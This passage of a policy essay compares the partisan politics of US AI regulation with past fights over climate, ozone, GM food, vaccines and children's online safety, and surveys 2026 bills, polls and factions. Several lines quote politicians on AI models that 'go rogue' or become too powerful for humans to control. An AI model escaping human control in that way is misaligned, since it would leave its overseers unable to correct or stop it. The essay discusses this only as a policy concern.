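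An American law would be better protected from repeal. Passing or repealing an ordinary statute takes 60 votes in the Senate. The Inflation Reduction Act was vulnerable because Congress passed it as a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, and could undo it the same way. A licensing law for AI models almost certainly couldn't use that route, so it would be harder to pass than the climate subsidies were, and harder to repeal. A hostile administration could still refuse to enforce it or weaken the regulations that implement it.

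### Is AI following the same path?

In 1997, senators objected to emissions limits that would bind the United States but not China and other developing countries. Opponents of AI rules already commonly make the same argument about a race with China. The objection has some force in both cases, because one country's restraint achieves less if its rivals carry on. But it is weaker against modest rules, such as efficiency standards for cars or short safety tests for AI, than against a national cap.

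Energy executives once asked for regulation, as some AI executives do now. In January 2007 companies including General Electric, Duke Energy and BP's American arm formed a partnership with environmental groups and called for a cap-and-trade law. Their proposals shaped the bill that the House passed. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, while the Senate was still working on its version. ExxonMobil had publicly supported a carbon tax for years when one of its lobbyists told an undercover reporter in 2021 that the tax would never happen and made a good talking point. The company's chief executive said the remarks did not represent its position.

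Despite this history, AI companies may be sincere when they support safeguards. But their response to a particular bill that would cost them money and might pass is a better test of their commitment.

Far more voters depend on the oil, coal and car industries than on frontier AI companies. Coal mines, oil wells, refineries and car plants employ people in most states, which is how polluters gained allies among Democrats as well as Republicans. A senator from West Virginia, for example, had to think about thousands of miners and their families. The handful of companies that develop frontier models employ few people outside a few cities, so hardly any senator has thousands of constituents who train AI models. These companies influence both parties mainly through donations and lobbying. That should make them easier to regulate than oil companies, though the advantage could shrink as data centers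 bring construction jobs and tax revenue to more places.

Climate policy also differs from AI regulation in what it costs households. Limits on emissions can raise gasoline and electricity prices, so opponents could tell voters that they would pay for the limits. Few people would notice the cost of testing a frontier model. Voters who worry about their electricity bills tend to blame data centers, so the argument about household costs, which did the most damage to climate policy, now helps the side that wants AI rules.

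Climate change gives little reason to expect that visible harm will bring the parties together. Gallup found that public concern was at least five points higher after each of the unusually warm winters of 2012, 2016 and 2017, so people do respond to what they see. Yet the share of Republicans who worry a great deal about climate change fell to 6% in 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded, after years of record temperatures. Once the parties have taken sides, people can look at the same heat wave and disagree about its cause. After an AI accident, they might argue in the same way over whether the model, its user or a careless company was to blame. A single disaster with an obvious cause would be harder to argue about than a slow rise in temperature, but the worst harms that people fear from frontier AI haven't happened, and voters can't see them coming.

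The greatest difference between AI and climate change is speed. Twenty-five years passed between Kyoto and the Inflation Reduction Act, and any one ton of carbon dioxide that Congress failed to prevent in 1997 was a small part of the total. Congress might not get a second chance with a technology that changes every few months. Fast change also leaves less time for the parties to drift apart through elections and retirements, as they did over race and abortion. But the share of Republicans who said warming had begun fell from 42% to 32% in only a year, so opinion can shift before a new generation of politicians takes office.

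Republican support for AI regulation is no broader now than Republican acceptance of climate science was in 2001, before it declined. That year, 52% of Republicans said that human activity was warming the planet. In early 2026, about the same share said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Support for AI regulation won't necessarily decline in the same way, because one question is about a fact and the other is about policy. But a small majority in one party does little to prevent a later decline, even if it looks like consensus at the time.

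The partisan divide over climate could also spread directly to AI. In Gallup's March poll, 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, slightly more than the 44% who worried that much about climate change, according to the Miami Herald (2026). A majority of Democrats worried a great deal about data centers, while no environmental problem in the poll worried more than 38% of Republicans that much. Complaints about noise, land and electricity bills have united neighbors from both parties, but a campaign that presents data centers mainly as a source of carbon emissions would ask Republicans to join a cause most of them have already rejected.

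## Do other technical risks follow the climate pattern?

The parties took decades to divide over climate change but less than a year to divide over Covid-19 vaccines, and they hardly divided over the ozone layer. These cases, along with genetically modified food, two older vaccines and children's safety online, vary in how far the parties split and in what governments did.

### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. This layer protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and in 1978 federal agencies banned most of these sprays. Manufacturers already had other propellants that cost no more, so they lost little.

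Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder. Producers formed a lobby in 1980 to fight further limits, and the largest, DuPont, cut back its research on substitutes once new rules looked unlikely. In May 1985, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The lobby endorsed international limits the next year. American producers worried that Congress might pass a law that bound them but not their European rivals, and DuPont could hope to sell the replacements.

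Ronald Reagan's administration was split over a treaty to limit CFCs. His interior secretary reportedly preferred advising people to wear hats and sunglasses, but Reagan sided with the negotiators. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed rich countries to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and the Senate approved it 83–0 in March 1988. Later that month DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

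People often credit this success to cheap substitutes, which regulation both depended on and helped create. Spray cans had a cheap substitute, but the replacements for refrigerator coolants were expensive and barely out of the laboratory. Companies had little reason to build factories for them until a rule guaranteed customers.

Some Republicans later turned against the treaty. In 1995 Representatives Tom DeLay and John Doolittle introduced bills to undo the CFC phaseout, but industry had already paid to switch and the bills failed. The treaty lost the unanimous support it had in 1988 once it dealt with climate change. In 2022 the Senate voted 69–27 for an amendment to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many products and don't harm ozone but do warm the planet. All 27 opponents were Republicans, even though American manufacturers supported the amendment.

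### Genetically modified food

Americans have long been uneasy about genetically modified (GM) food, and the parties barely differ on it. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said GM food was worse for health than other food. In a 2013 New York Times poll, 93% of respondents wanted it labeled, a larger majority than Quinnipiac found for AI safety standards.

Federal rules have stayed modest anyway. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that most GM foods needed no special approval, and developers consult the agency voluntarily before selling them. Campaigners tried to require labels through state referendums. A California measure led by about two to one in a September 2012 poll, but seed and food companies spent roughly $46 million against it, about five times what supporters spent. It lost in November with just under 49% of the vote.

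Vermont's legislature passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Before it took effect in July 2016, food companies that had opposed labels asked Congress for a single national rule, and Congress passed one that month. The federal law overrides Vermont's and lets companies print a scannable code instead of text. It requires disclosure but no safety testing.

If the AI industry comes to fear a state law as much as food companies feared Vermont's GM labeling law, Congress may quickly pass a weak federal law. Support from both parties got the federal GM labeling compromise through the Senate 63–30, but the law still wasn't strict.

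### Covid-19 vaccines

In May 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine existed, 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans told Pew they would take one. By February 2021, 83% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans had taken one or planned to, so the gap had grown from 14 points to 27 in nine months.

The partisan gap over COVID-19 vaccines grew even though Trump's administration had paid for much of their development and Trump wanted credit for them. The parties had already fought over lockdowns and masks, and many conservative broadcasters cast doubt on the vaccines. Republicans might have been more willing to get vaccinated if they had heard more support for it from their own side. In a 2021 experiment by Sophia Pink and colleagues, unvaccinated Republicans who watched Republican politicians endorse vaccination reported intentions to get vaccinated about 7% higher than those who watched Democrats endorse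 it.

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, examined whether Republicans then died at higher rates. They matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to 2017 voter files. Florida's files record party registration. In Ohio, the researchers counted people as members of a party if they had recently voted in its primary. They left out independents and anyone who died before age 25.

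The researchers used deaths from 2018 and 2019 to predict how many people of each party, age group and county would have died each week without a pandemic. They counted deaths above that prediction as excess deaths.

Through March 2021, deaths were 19.4% above the prediction among Republicans and 18.8% above it among Democrats. All adults in both states could get a vaccine from April, and over the rest of the year the excess was 25.8% among Republicans and 18.1% among Democrats. After adjusting for age and state, the estimated Republican excess was 0.9 percentage points below the Democratic one in the first period, a difference that could be due to chance, and 7.7 points above it in the second.

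Wallace and colleagues also express the later gap as a 43% higher excess death rate among Republicans. This figure compares only the deaths above the number the researchers predicted. For every 1,000 predicted deaths in each party, about 1,258 Republicans and 1,181 Democrats died, so total deaths relative to the prediction were only about 7% higher among Republicans.

The timing is the best evidence that vaccination was responsible. If Republicans had simply been less healthy or less willing to wear masks, the gap should have appeared in 2020. The gap was also widest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost absent where they were highest. But Wallace and colleagues didn't know who was vaccinated or what anyone died of, and later variants of the virus may have affected the two groups differently. Nearly all of the gap came from Ohio. In Florida it wasn't statistically significant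 over the whole pandemic, and among people aged 65 to 74 Democrats had the higher excess death rate.

Party affiliation may also partly reflect other differences in health. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that ideology became a better predictor of Americans' health during the 2010s, before the pandemic, but its link with mortality became consistently significant only after 2020.

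The government made Covid-19 vaccines free and gave them to most adults despite the party split. The split hindered compulsory measures more. President Biden ordered large employers to require vaccination or regular tests, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022.

### Two vaccines with different introductions

The hepatitis B virus and human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex and cause cancer, and vaccines prevent both. Americans accepted the hepatitis B vaccine but later fought over the one for HPV. Kahan (2013) argues in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that this happened because they first heard about the HPV vaccine as a political dispute.

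In 1991, the federal government recommended hepatitis B shots for all infants. State health boards then required the vaccine for school enrollment, usually without a vote in the legislature. Parents mostly heard about the vaccine from their pediatrician.

*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) describes how Merck sought fast-track approval for Gardasil, the first HPV vaccine. This limited the vaccine to girls and women at first, because cervical cancer was the disease serious enough to justify the speed. The FDA approved it in 2006. Merck then paid for a campaign to get state legislatures to require it for school, working through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives distrusted for its views on sex education and abortion.

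Merck also gave money to the Republican governor of Texas, Rick Perry, who ordered girls to have the vaccine. Reporters discovered the donations, the Texas legislature overturned the order and Merck ended its campaign. Dozens of states had considered requiring the vaccine, but only Virginia's legislature required it, after Merck agreed to build a factory there.

Merck was in a hurry because its rival GlaxoSmithKline was about to bring out its own HPV vaccine. If Merck had waited about three years, the FDA would probably have approved Gardasil for both sexes from the start. Religious groups had said they wouldn't oppose the vaccine as long as states didn't make it compulsory.

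By the time Kahan was writing, 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV shots. About 90% of children had received the hepatitis B vaccine while legislatures were arguing about HPV. In an experiment that Kahan and others published in 2010, people with different cultural values disagreed more about the HPV vaccine after reading balanced information. They disagreed most when the experts on each side seemed to hold the values people expected, and less when the experts' apparent values were surprising.

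The experiment supports one step in Kahan's argument, that signs of group conflict can divide people. It can't show that those signs explain the difference between the two vaccines. Hepatitis B shots went to babies of both sexes and HPV shots to girls of 11 or 12, which made the link to sexual activity much harder to ignore. Politics had also become more partisan by 2006. Teenagers see doctors less often than infants do, and few states required the HPV vaccine, so its coverage might have been low even without controversy. With only two vaccines and at least four differences between them, nobody can tell how much the way they were introduced mattered. HPV coverage later rose, to about six in ten teenagers in 2023, although hardly any more states had made the vaccine compulsory.

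A vaccine introduced with little controversy can also become contested later. In December 2025, advisers appointed by Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B shot at birth, according to CDC's *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants* (2025). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* (2025) found that just before the vote, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, counting independents who leaned toward each party, said they would probably recommend the vaccine for a newborn in their household. A federal judge suspended the advisers' votes in March 2026.

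The share of newborns who got the hepatitis B vaccine within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 69.0% in 2025 and 65.6% in the first half of 2026. The recent figures come from the records of 1.3 million infants (Hillenbrand, 2026, *Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccination Falls to 65.6% in US Infants*). About three-quarters of the drop had happened by 2025, so it is hard to blame the advisers for most of it. The decline began in mid-2023, and Masters (2026), in *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, ties it to growing reluctance about vaccines. Distrust of the Covid-19 vaccines may have spread to the hepatitis B vaccine, which parents had accepted for three decades.

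The distrust hasn't spread evenly across vaccines. In a survey of 1,000 voters by Trump's campaign pollster, only 22% of Trump supporters called the Covid-19 vaccine important, compared with 69% for hepatitis B and 77% for measles (Asianet Newsable, *Trump pollster quietly tells Republicans voters still trust childhood vaccines*). At least 90% of Harris voters called each of the three important.

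For AI, Kahan's comparison suggests that a rule's sponsor and where people first hear about it could matter as much as its content. But supporters of AI rules can't easily copy the hepatitis B route. Health boards could act quietly because legislatures had already given them the power, but no federal agency has the power to license frontier models. Vaccine makers also wanted the boards to act, whereas AI companies could probably resist a rule they opposed more easily if the public paid little attention.

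### Children's online safety

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give social media companies a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024. The bill also had committed supporters, which many popular measures lack. techyes' *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024) describes a mother who, in December 2024, was on her 14th trip to Congress.

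House Republican leaders didn't allow a vote on the bill in 2024, saying they feared for free expression online. Technology companies lobbied against it, and civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid being sued. The bill expired at the end of that Congress, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

The House now has its own version, without the duty of care. A House committee approved it along party lines in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). On June 29 the full House passed it as part of the KIDS Act package, by 267 votes to 117, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the Senate version, rejected it the same day as "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's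 *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026)).

The Senate Commerce Committee has since approved the Senate's version by voice vote, along with bills on children's use of chatbots and AI toys (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). In early August, just before Congress's summer recess, CT Mirror (2026) called scheduling a major hurdle. The chambers apparently still hadn't agreed on a text in early December, and both versions will expire on January 3 if Congress doesn't pass one.

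Members of Congress risk little politically from this delay, even when votes are recorded, because nearly all of them can claim to have supported one of the two rival bills. A senator can say she supported KOSA, and a representative can say he voted for the KIDS Act. The same could happen with AI regulation if the House passes incident reporting and the Senate insists on licensing.

The Take It Down Act became law during the same years, perhaps because publishing intimate images without consent is a narrow and obvious wrong. There is much more to argue about in a general duty to prevent harm.

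### What the cases have in common

The ratings of salience in the table are rough judgments, because pollsters didn't ask comparable questions about each risk.

| Risk | Party gap | Salience | Organized opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985–88 | None in the Senate vote, 83–0 | High | Chemical companies, until 1986 | Binding cuts in CFCs |
| GM food, 2012–16 | 1 point on health risks | Low, except in a few states | Seed and food companies | Weak labels and no mandatory safety tests |
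| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020–22 | 27 points by February 2021 | Very high | Activists, broadcasters and some Republican politicians | Free vaccines, but no general employer mandate |
| HPV vaccine, 2006–07 | A cultural split that overlapped with party | High for a short time | Religious conservatives and opponents of mandates | One state required it |
| Hepatitis B vaccine, 1990s | None visible | Low | Very little | School requirements in most states |
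| Children's online safety, 2022–26 | Almost none in the Senate vote, 91–3 | Moderate, with very committed parents | Technology companies and civil liberties groups | No law |

Governments adopted strong rules on ozone and hepatitis B, but not in the other four cases. Opposition distinguishes the successes from the failures better than party agreement or salience does. Chemical companies had stopped fighting limits by the time the Senate voted on ozone, and hardly anyone organized against the hepatitis B vaccine. In the four failures, opponents were still fighting when officials had to decide. The parties agreed in both successes, but they also agreed in two of the failures, on GM food and, in the Senate, on children's online safety. Salience was high for ozone but low for hepatitis B.

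Even the weakening of industry opposition may not be a separate cause of regulation. DuPont changed its position partly because it expected regulation, so political pressure weakened the opposition, and weaker opposition in turn made regulation easier. AI companies might likewise accept a federal rule once they think one is coming.

Six cases are also too few to identify a cause. Someone looking for what the successes share could check dozens of features, such as cost, timing, the president's party or how frightening the harm is. Suppose 20 features have no effect, and a coin toss decides whether each is present in each case. The chance that a given feature matches the results in all six cases is 1 in 64, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (63/64)^20, or about 27%.

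The choice of cases is also a problem. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that picking cases by their known outcomes can produce patterns that wouldn't appear in a wider sample. Ozone is famous because it went unusually well, and Covid-19 because it divided the country. Risks that agencies handled without much argument, or that nobody acted on, are rarely chosen for comparison.

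Even a few cases can disprove a claim that something always happens. Ozone shows that Congress can act on a technical risk without the parties splitting over it first, even when the opponents are rich industries. Covid-19 shows that the parties can split in less than a generation, and children's online safety shows that a bill can get 91 votes in the Senate and still not become law.

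## Are politicians and movements dividing over AI?

On race and abortion, politicians divided by party years before voters did. If AI follows the same pattern, the split should appear in what politicians and organized groups do before it appears in polls. By December 2026, party leaders had started to take opposite sides, but many of the arguments about AI were between members of the same party.

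### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The earliest repeated survey of American officials found a party gap over AI regulation that seemed to be shrinking. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the gap from 32 points to 16.

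The increase in overall support was statistically significant, but the difference between the parties' increases was not, so it is less certain that the gap between them narrowed. Many of the opinions were also tentative. About half the officials said they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI.

Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar effects from AI but wanted different policies, especially when a proposal resembled old disputes over taxes or welfare. The estimated party gap on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was nearly three times as wide as the gap on rules to keep AI systems safe, robust and fair. Hatz and colleagues found no significant gap on stricter data privacy rules. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern in state legislatures, where a bill's policy area affected how much it divided the parties.

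### The fight over state laws

In July 2025, in the most lopsided vote on AI in Congress, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision discouraging state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House had passed the bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate's version would have denied states that regulated AI a share of $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI projects. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors had objected, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues.

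That vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. Senators were also deciding only whether to stop the states from acting, so one who wanted a strict federal law and one who wanted none could both vote with the 99.

Still, Republicans did much to defeat the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect musicians and children, negotiated a compromise with Cruz, abandoned it and then sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and would have voted no if she had known.

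Late in 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill but gave up. Trump continued the effort on December 11 with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over those laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out while pressing for AI rules of his own.

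Democrats also split over preemption in June 2026, when Lori Trahan joined the Republican Jay Obernolte in proposing a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats under Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed the preemption clause. Republican leaders didn't adopt the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill.

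*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October party leaders were also annoyed with Trahan for bypassing them. She had been the best-known Democrat willing to trade state laws for a federal one, but within six months she had stopped offering that trade, and her revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, thinks no compromise is possible without the trade.

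The two parties' leaders in Congress disagree more about preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws, than about any other AI question. The partisan divide is less clear among governors, because Republican governors would also lose power under a federal override.

### What the states have done

California, New York and Illinois have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI, with rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). Democrats control all three state governments.

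Republican-controlled states have also passed AI laws, but usually on other subjects. In 2024, Tennessee passed a law protecting singers from AI imitations of their voices. A 2025 Texas law bans developing AI systems with the intent of encouraging people to harm themselves.

The difference may partly reflect political risk as well as belief, because Republican legislators have more to lose than Democrats by defying a Republican president. But that risk may be smaller than it looks, since Doug Fiefia won his primary in Utah despite White House opposition to his AI bill.

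### Who puts their name on a bill

Congress hasn't held a recorded floor vote on rules for frontier models, so sponsorship is the best record of where members stand. The table lists the main sponsors of eight proposals.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Republican, Democrat |
| Original FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Republican, Democrat |
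| Senate draft on testing and reporting catastrophic risks, September 2026 | Thune, Klobuchar | Republican, Democrat |
| Kill-switch bill, September 2026 | Kennedy | Republican |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders, Casar | Independent, Democrat |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Trahan | Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Jacobs, Beyer, Maloy | Two Democrats, one Republican |
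| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Schiff | Democrat |

Republicans led or shared in four of the first five proposals. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican among the five sponsors of the last three. The midterms are a simpler explanation for this change than Republicans backing away from regulation, though that is possible too. Democrats will soon run the committees, so they have more reason to write bills now. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, so it isn't clear that he has backed away either.

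Bills with bipartisan sponsors still weren't close to passing. In September, senators said the Hawley, Kennedy and Sanders proposals weren't advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The Senate's bipartisan safety talks were the most likely route to a law in 2026, but negotiators disagreed over how far to go, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

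### Republicans against Republicans

Trump has sided with the technology investors who want to build faster and regulate less. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September he blamed safety warnings on "negative forces" and said "Whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic think development is going too fast, they can slow down by themselves. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, which is a reason to want a rule that binds them all.

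House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's argument and rejected an emergency moratorium. But he said he would call the House back to vote "if we had the solution", and asked for a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. That leaves him more room to change course than Sacks has.

Vice President JD Vance shares the investors' dislike of regulation but distrusts the largest companies. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse", according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He worries that big companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford.

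Populists share this distrust but draw the opposite conclusion. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is investigating AI's "existential risk" and told a conservative conference in 2025 that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has complained that the government regulates nail salons more strictly than AI. In October, Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, described Hawley's campaign as exposing a split in the party.

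China hawks want the United States to stay ahead, so they tend to oppose a slowdown. A hawk could consistently vote for security tests on frontier models while opposing any limit on how fast the models improve. Many hawks also want to keep advanced chips out of China, which puts them at odds with Nvidia, the largest maker of those chips. In December, Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether a customer had diverted chips to China. Huang said he hadn't known of any diversion. Republican Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren was just as hostile.

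Religious and child-safety conservatives are a fourth group. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged Trump to win the AI race but warned against autonomous machines that people can't control. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders alongside Common Cause and Public Citizen, which are usually allied with Democrats.

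Some Republicans outside these groups have moved toward regulation too. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Rogers then lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive Democrat who wants a new agency to regulate AI. El-Sayed supports regulation more strongly than Rogers, but Rogers was one of the few Republicans who could have argued for it inside their own party. If the same happened in other swing states, the parties in Congress could move apart on AI without anyone changing their mind, as Adams thinks they did on abortion.

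### Democrats against Democrats

Democrats mostly agree that the government should regulate AI and disagree about how much. Progressives propose the most drastic measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause advanced development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators. At a conference in September, Casar said, "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control." Sanders has also proposed that the federal government take half of each major AI company and seats on its board.

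Other Democrats prefer familiar remedies. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a select committee with the power to subpoena witnesses. Trahan said her first draft would address AI's threats "without smothering American innovation". In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to break into more than two camps. One party insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Some Democrats would start with rules that most people already accept, such as the disclosure requirements in California and New York. Others have taken up the AI safety lobby's demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports.

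The movements allied with the party don't want the same things either. Unions worry about jobs, civil rights groups worry about biased decisions, and more than 200 environmental organizations called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centers. Construction unions have reason to oppose a moratorium because their members build data centers. The risks of frontier models are a secondary concern for most of these groups, so they might endorse a bill about testing but do little to help pass it.

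Democratic governors have often been more protective of the industry than the party's legislators. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict bill on frontier AI in 2024, then signed a milder one in 2025. He also vetoed a union-backed bill to limit employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. Kathy Hochul of New York got legislators to weaken the RAISE Act. Jared Polis of Colorado signed, with misgivings, a law on AI discrimination and later supported a federal pause on state AI laws.

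Governors who want to be president may now see more to gain from regulating AI. *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) reports that Newsom issued an AI executive order in September 2026, and that he and JB Pritzker of Illinois have both put more emphasis on safety. Newsom's earlier vetoes make it hard to know how he would treat a bill that AI companies strongly opposed.

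### How AI gets drawn into older arguments

People who have no opinion about AI licensing may have strong opinions about censorship, billionaires or religion. If a politician connects AI to one of those subjects, the politician's followers can take a side without learning anything about frontier models.

Of the issues connected to AI, "woke AI" is the most likely to divide people by party. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of America's founders and other historical figures with the wrong race or sex, and conservatives took the images as proof that the company had built its politics into the model. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers.

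Vance made a similar complaint in Paris in February 2025, when he listed preventing ideological censorship among the administration's four priorities for AI. Many Democrats worry about bias too, but they usually mean software that treats Black applicants or defendants unfairly. A rule against "biased AI" would therefore mean nearly opposite things to the two parties. Testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid avoids this problem, as long as the evaluators don't also judge the opinions in its answers.

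Hostility to technology billionaires is common in both parties. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports that both men appeared in September at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI. Sanders told the heads of AI companies to "stop pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs". Yet Janssen thought it unclear how the shared anger would lead to action, and some of it could easily become partisan. As long as AI executives support Trump, Democrats can attack them and him together, which would make it awkward for a Republican to join in.

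Even public ownership of AI companies has supporters on both sides, though Trump and Sanders probably agree on less than that suggests. In June Trump said he would discuss federal stakes in the companies so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". He was talking about sharing the profits, while Sanders wants the government to use its shares to block harmful decisions.

Fear of losing jobs to AI also crosses party lines, but the parties disagree about how to respond. In 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. Casar and Sara Jacobs have since proposed a tax program to protect workers, and Gallego has called for public jobs modeled on the New Deal. Republicans already oppose most such programs, and the local officials' answers on basic income suggest that agreement about AI and jobs would not extend to them.

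Religious arguments mostly work against a party split, because they give conservatives a reason to accept limits that doesn't depend on trusting the government or liking Democrats. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI raises new questions about human dignity and labor, as the Industrial Revolution did in the time of Leo XIII. Religious leaders can also reach people who would ignore a Democratic senator. Child safety also appeals across party lines, but neither cause leads directly to rules for frontier developers. A parent may want chatbots kept away from children but have no view on how companies should test a model that writes computer viruses.

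Critics also accuse the safety movement of serving someone else's interests. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules that govern it. In its simplest form, a large company welcomes a rule because it hurts smaller rivals more. If complying costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million.

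That is a good reason to check who a rule covers. It is less persuasive against bills that put heavier duties on larger developers, like the original FRONTIER Act, because these burden the supposed beneficiaries most. It also doesn't explain why unions, churches and a few Republican senators want regulation. But a company can support a rule out of both conviction and self-interest, and many progressives share Vance's suspicion of the largest companies.

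The accusation becomes more partisan when critics connect safety to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. One of its largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, is a major Democratic donor. A Republican voter who hears that AI safety is a project of wealthy Democrats has a partisan reason to oppose a bill, whatever its merits. Bannon and Hawley help supporters of regulation partly by making that story harder to believe.

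### Have the parties begun to sort?

The strongest evidence that politicians and movements are dividing over AI is the behavior of their leaders. Trump opposes binding rules, while Democratic leaders call the issue urgent. Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats are turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential election. If Vance became the Republican nominee and faced Newsom or Pritzker, voters would hear opposite messages about AI from the two candidates.

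Some organized groups are also aligning with one party. Guardrails Action and other progressive groups warned candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). On the other side, Irwin and colleagues report that the directors of Innovation Council Action include executives from Sacks's venture capital firm and an apparent political consultant who oversees Vance's relations with donors. In Zaller's later account, groups like these play the leading role in changing parties. But the two largest AI super PAC networks still support candidates in both parties.

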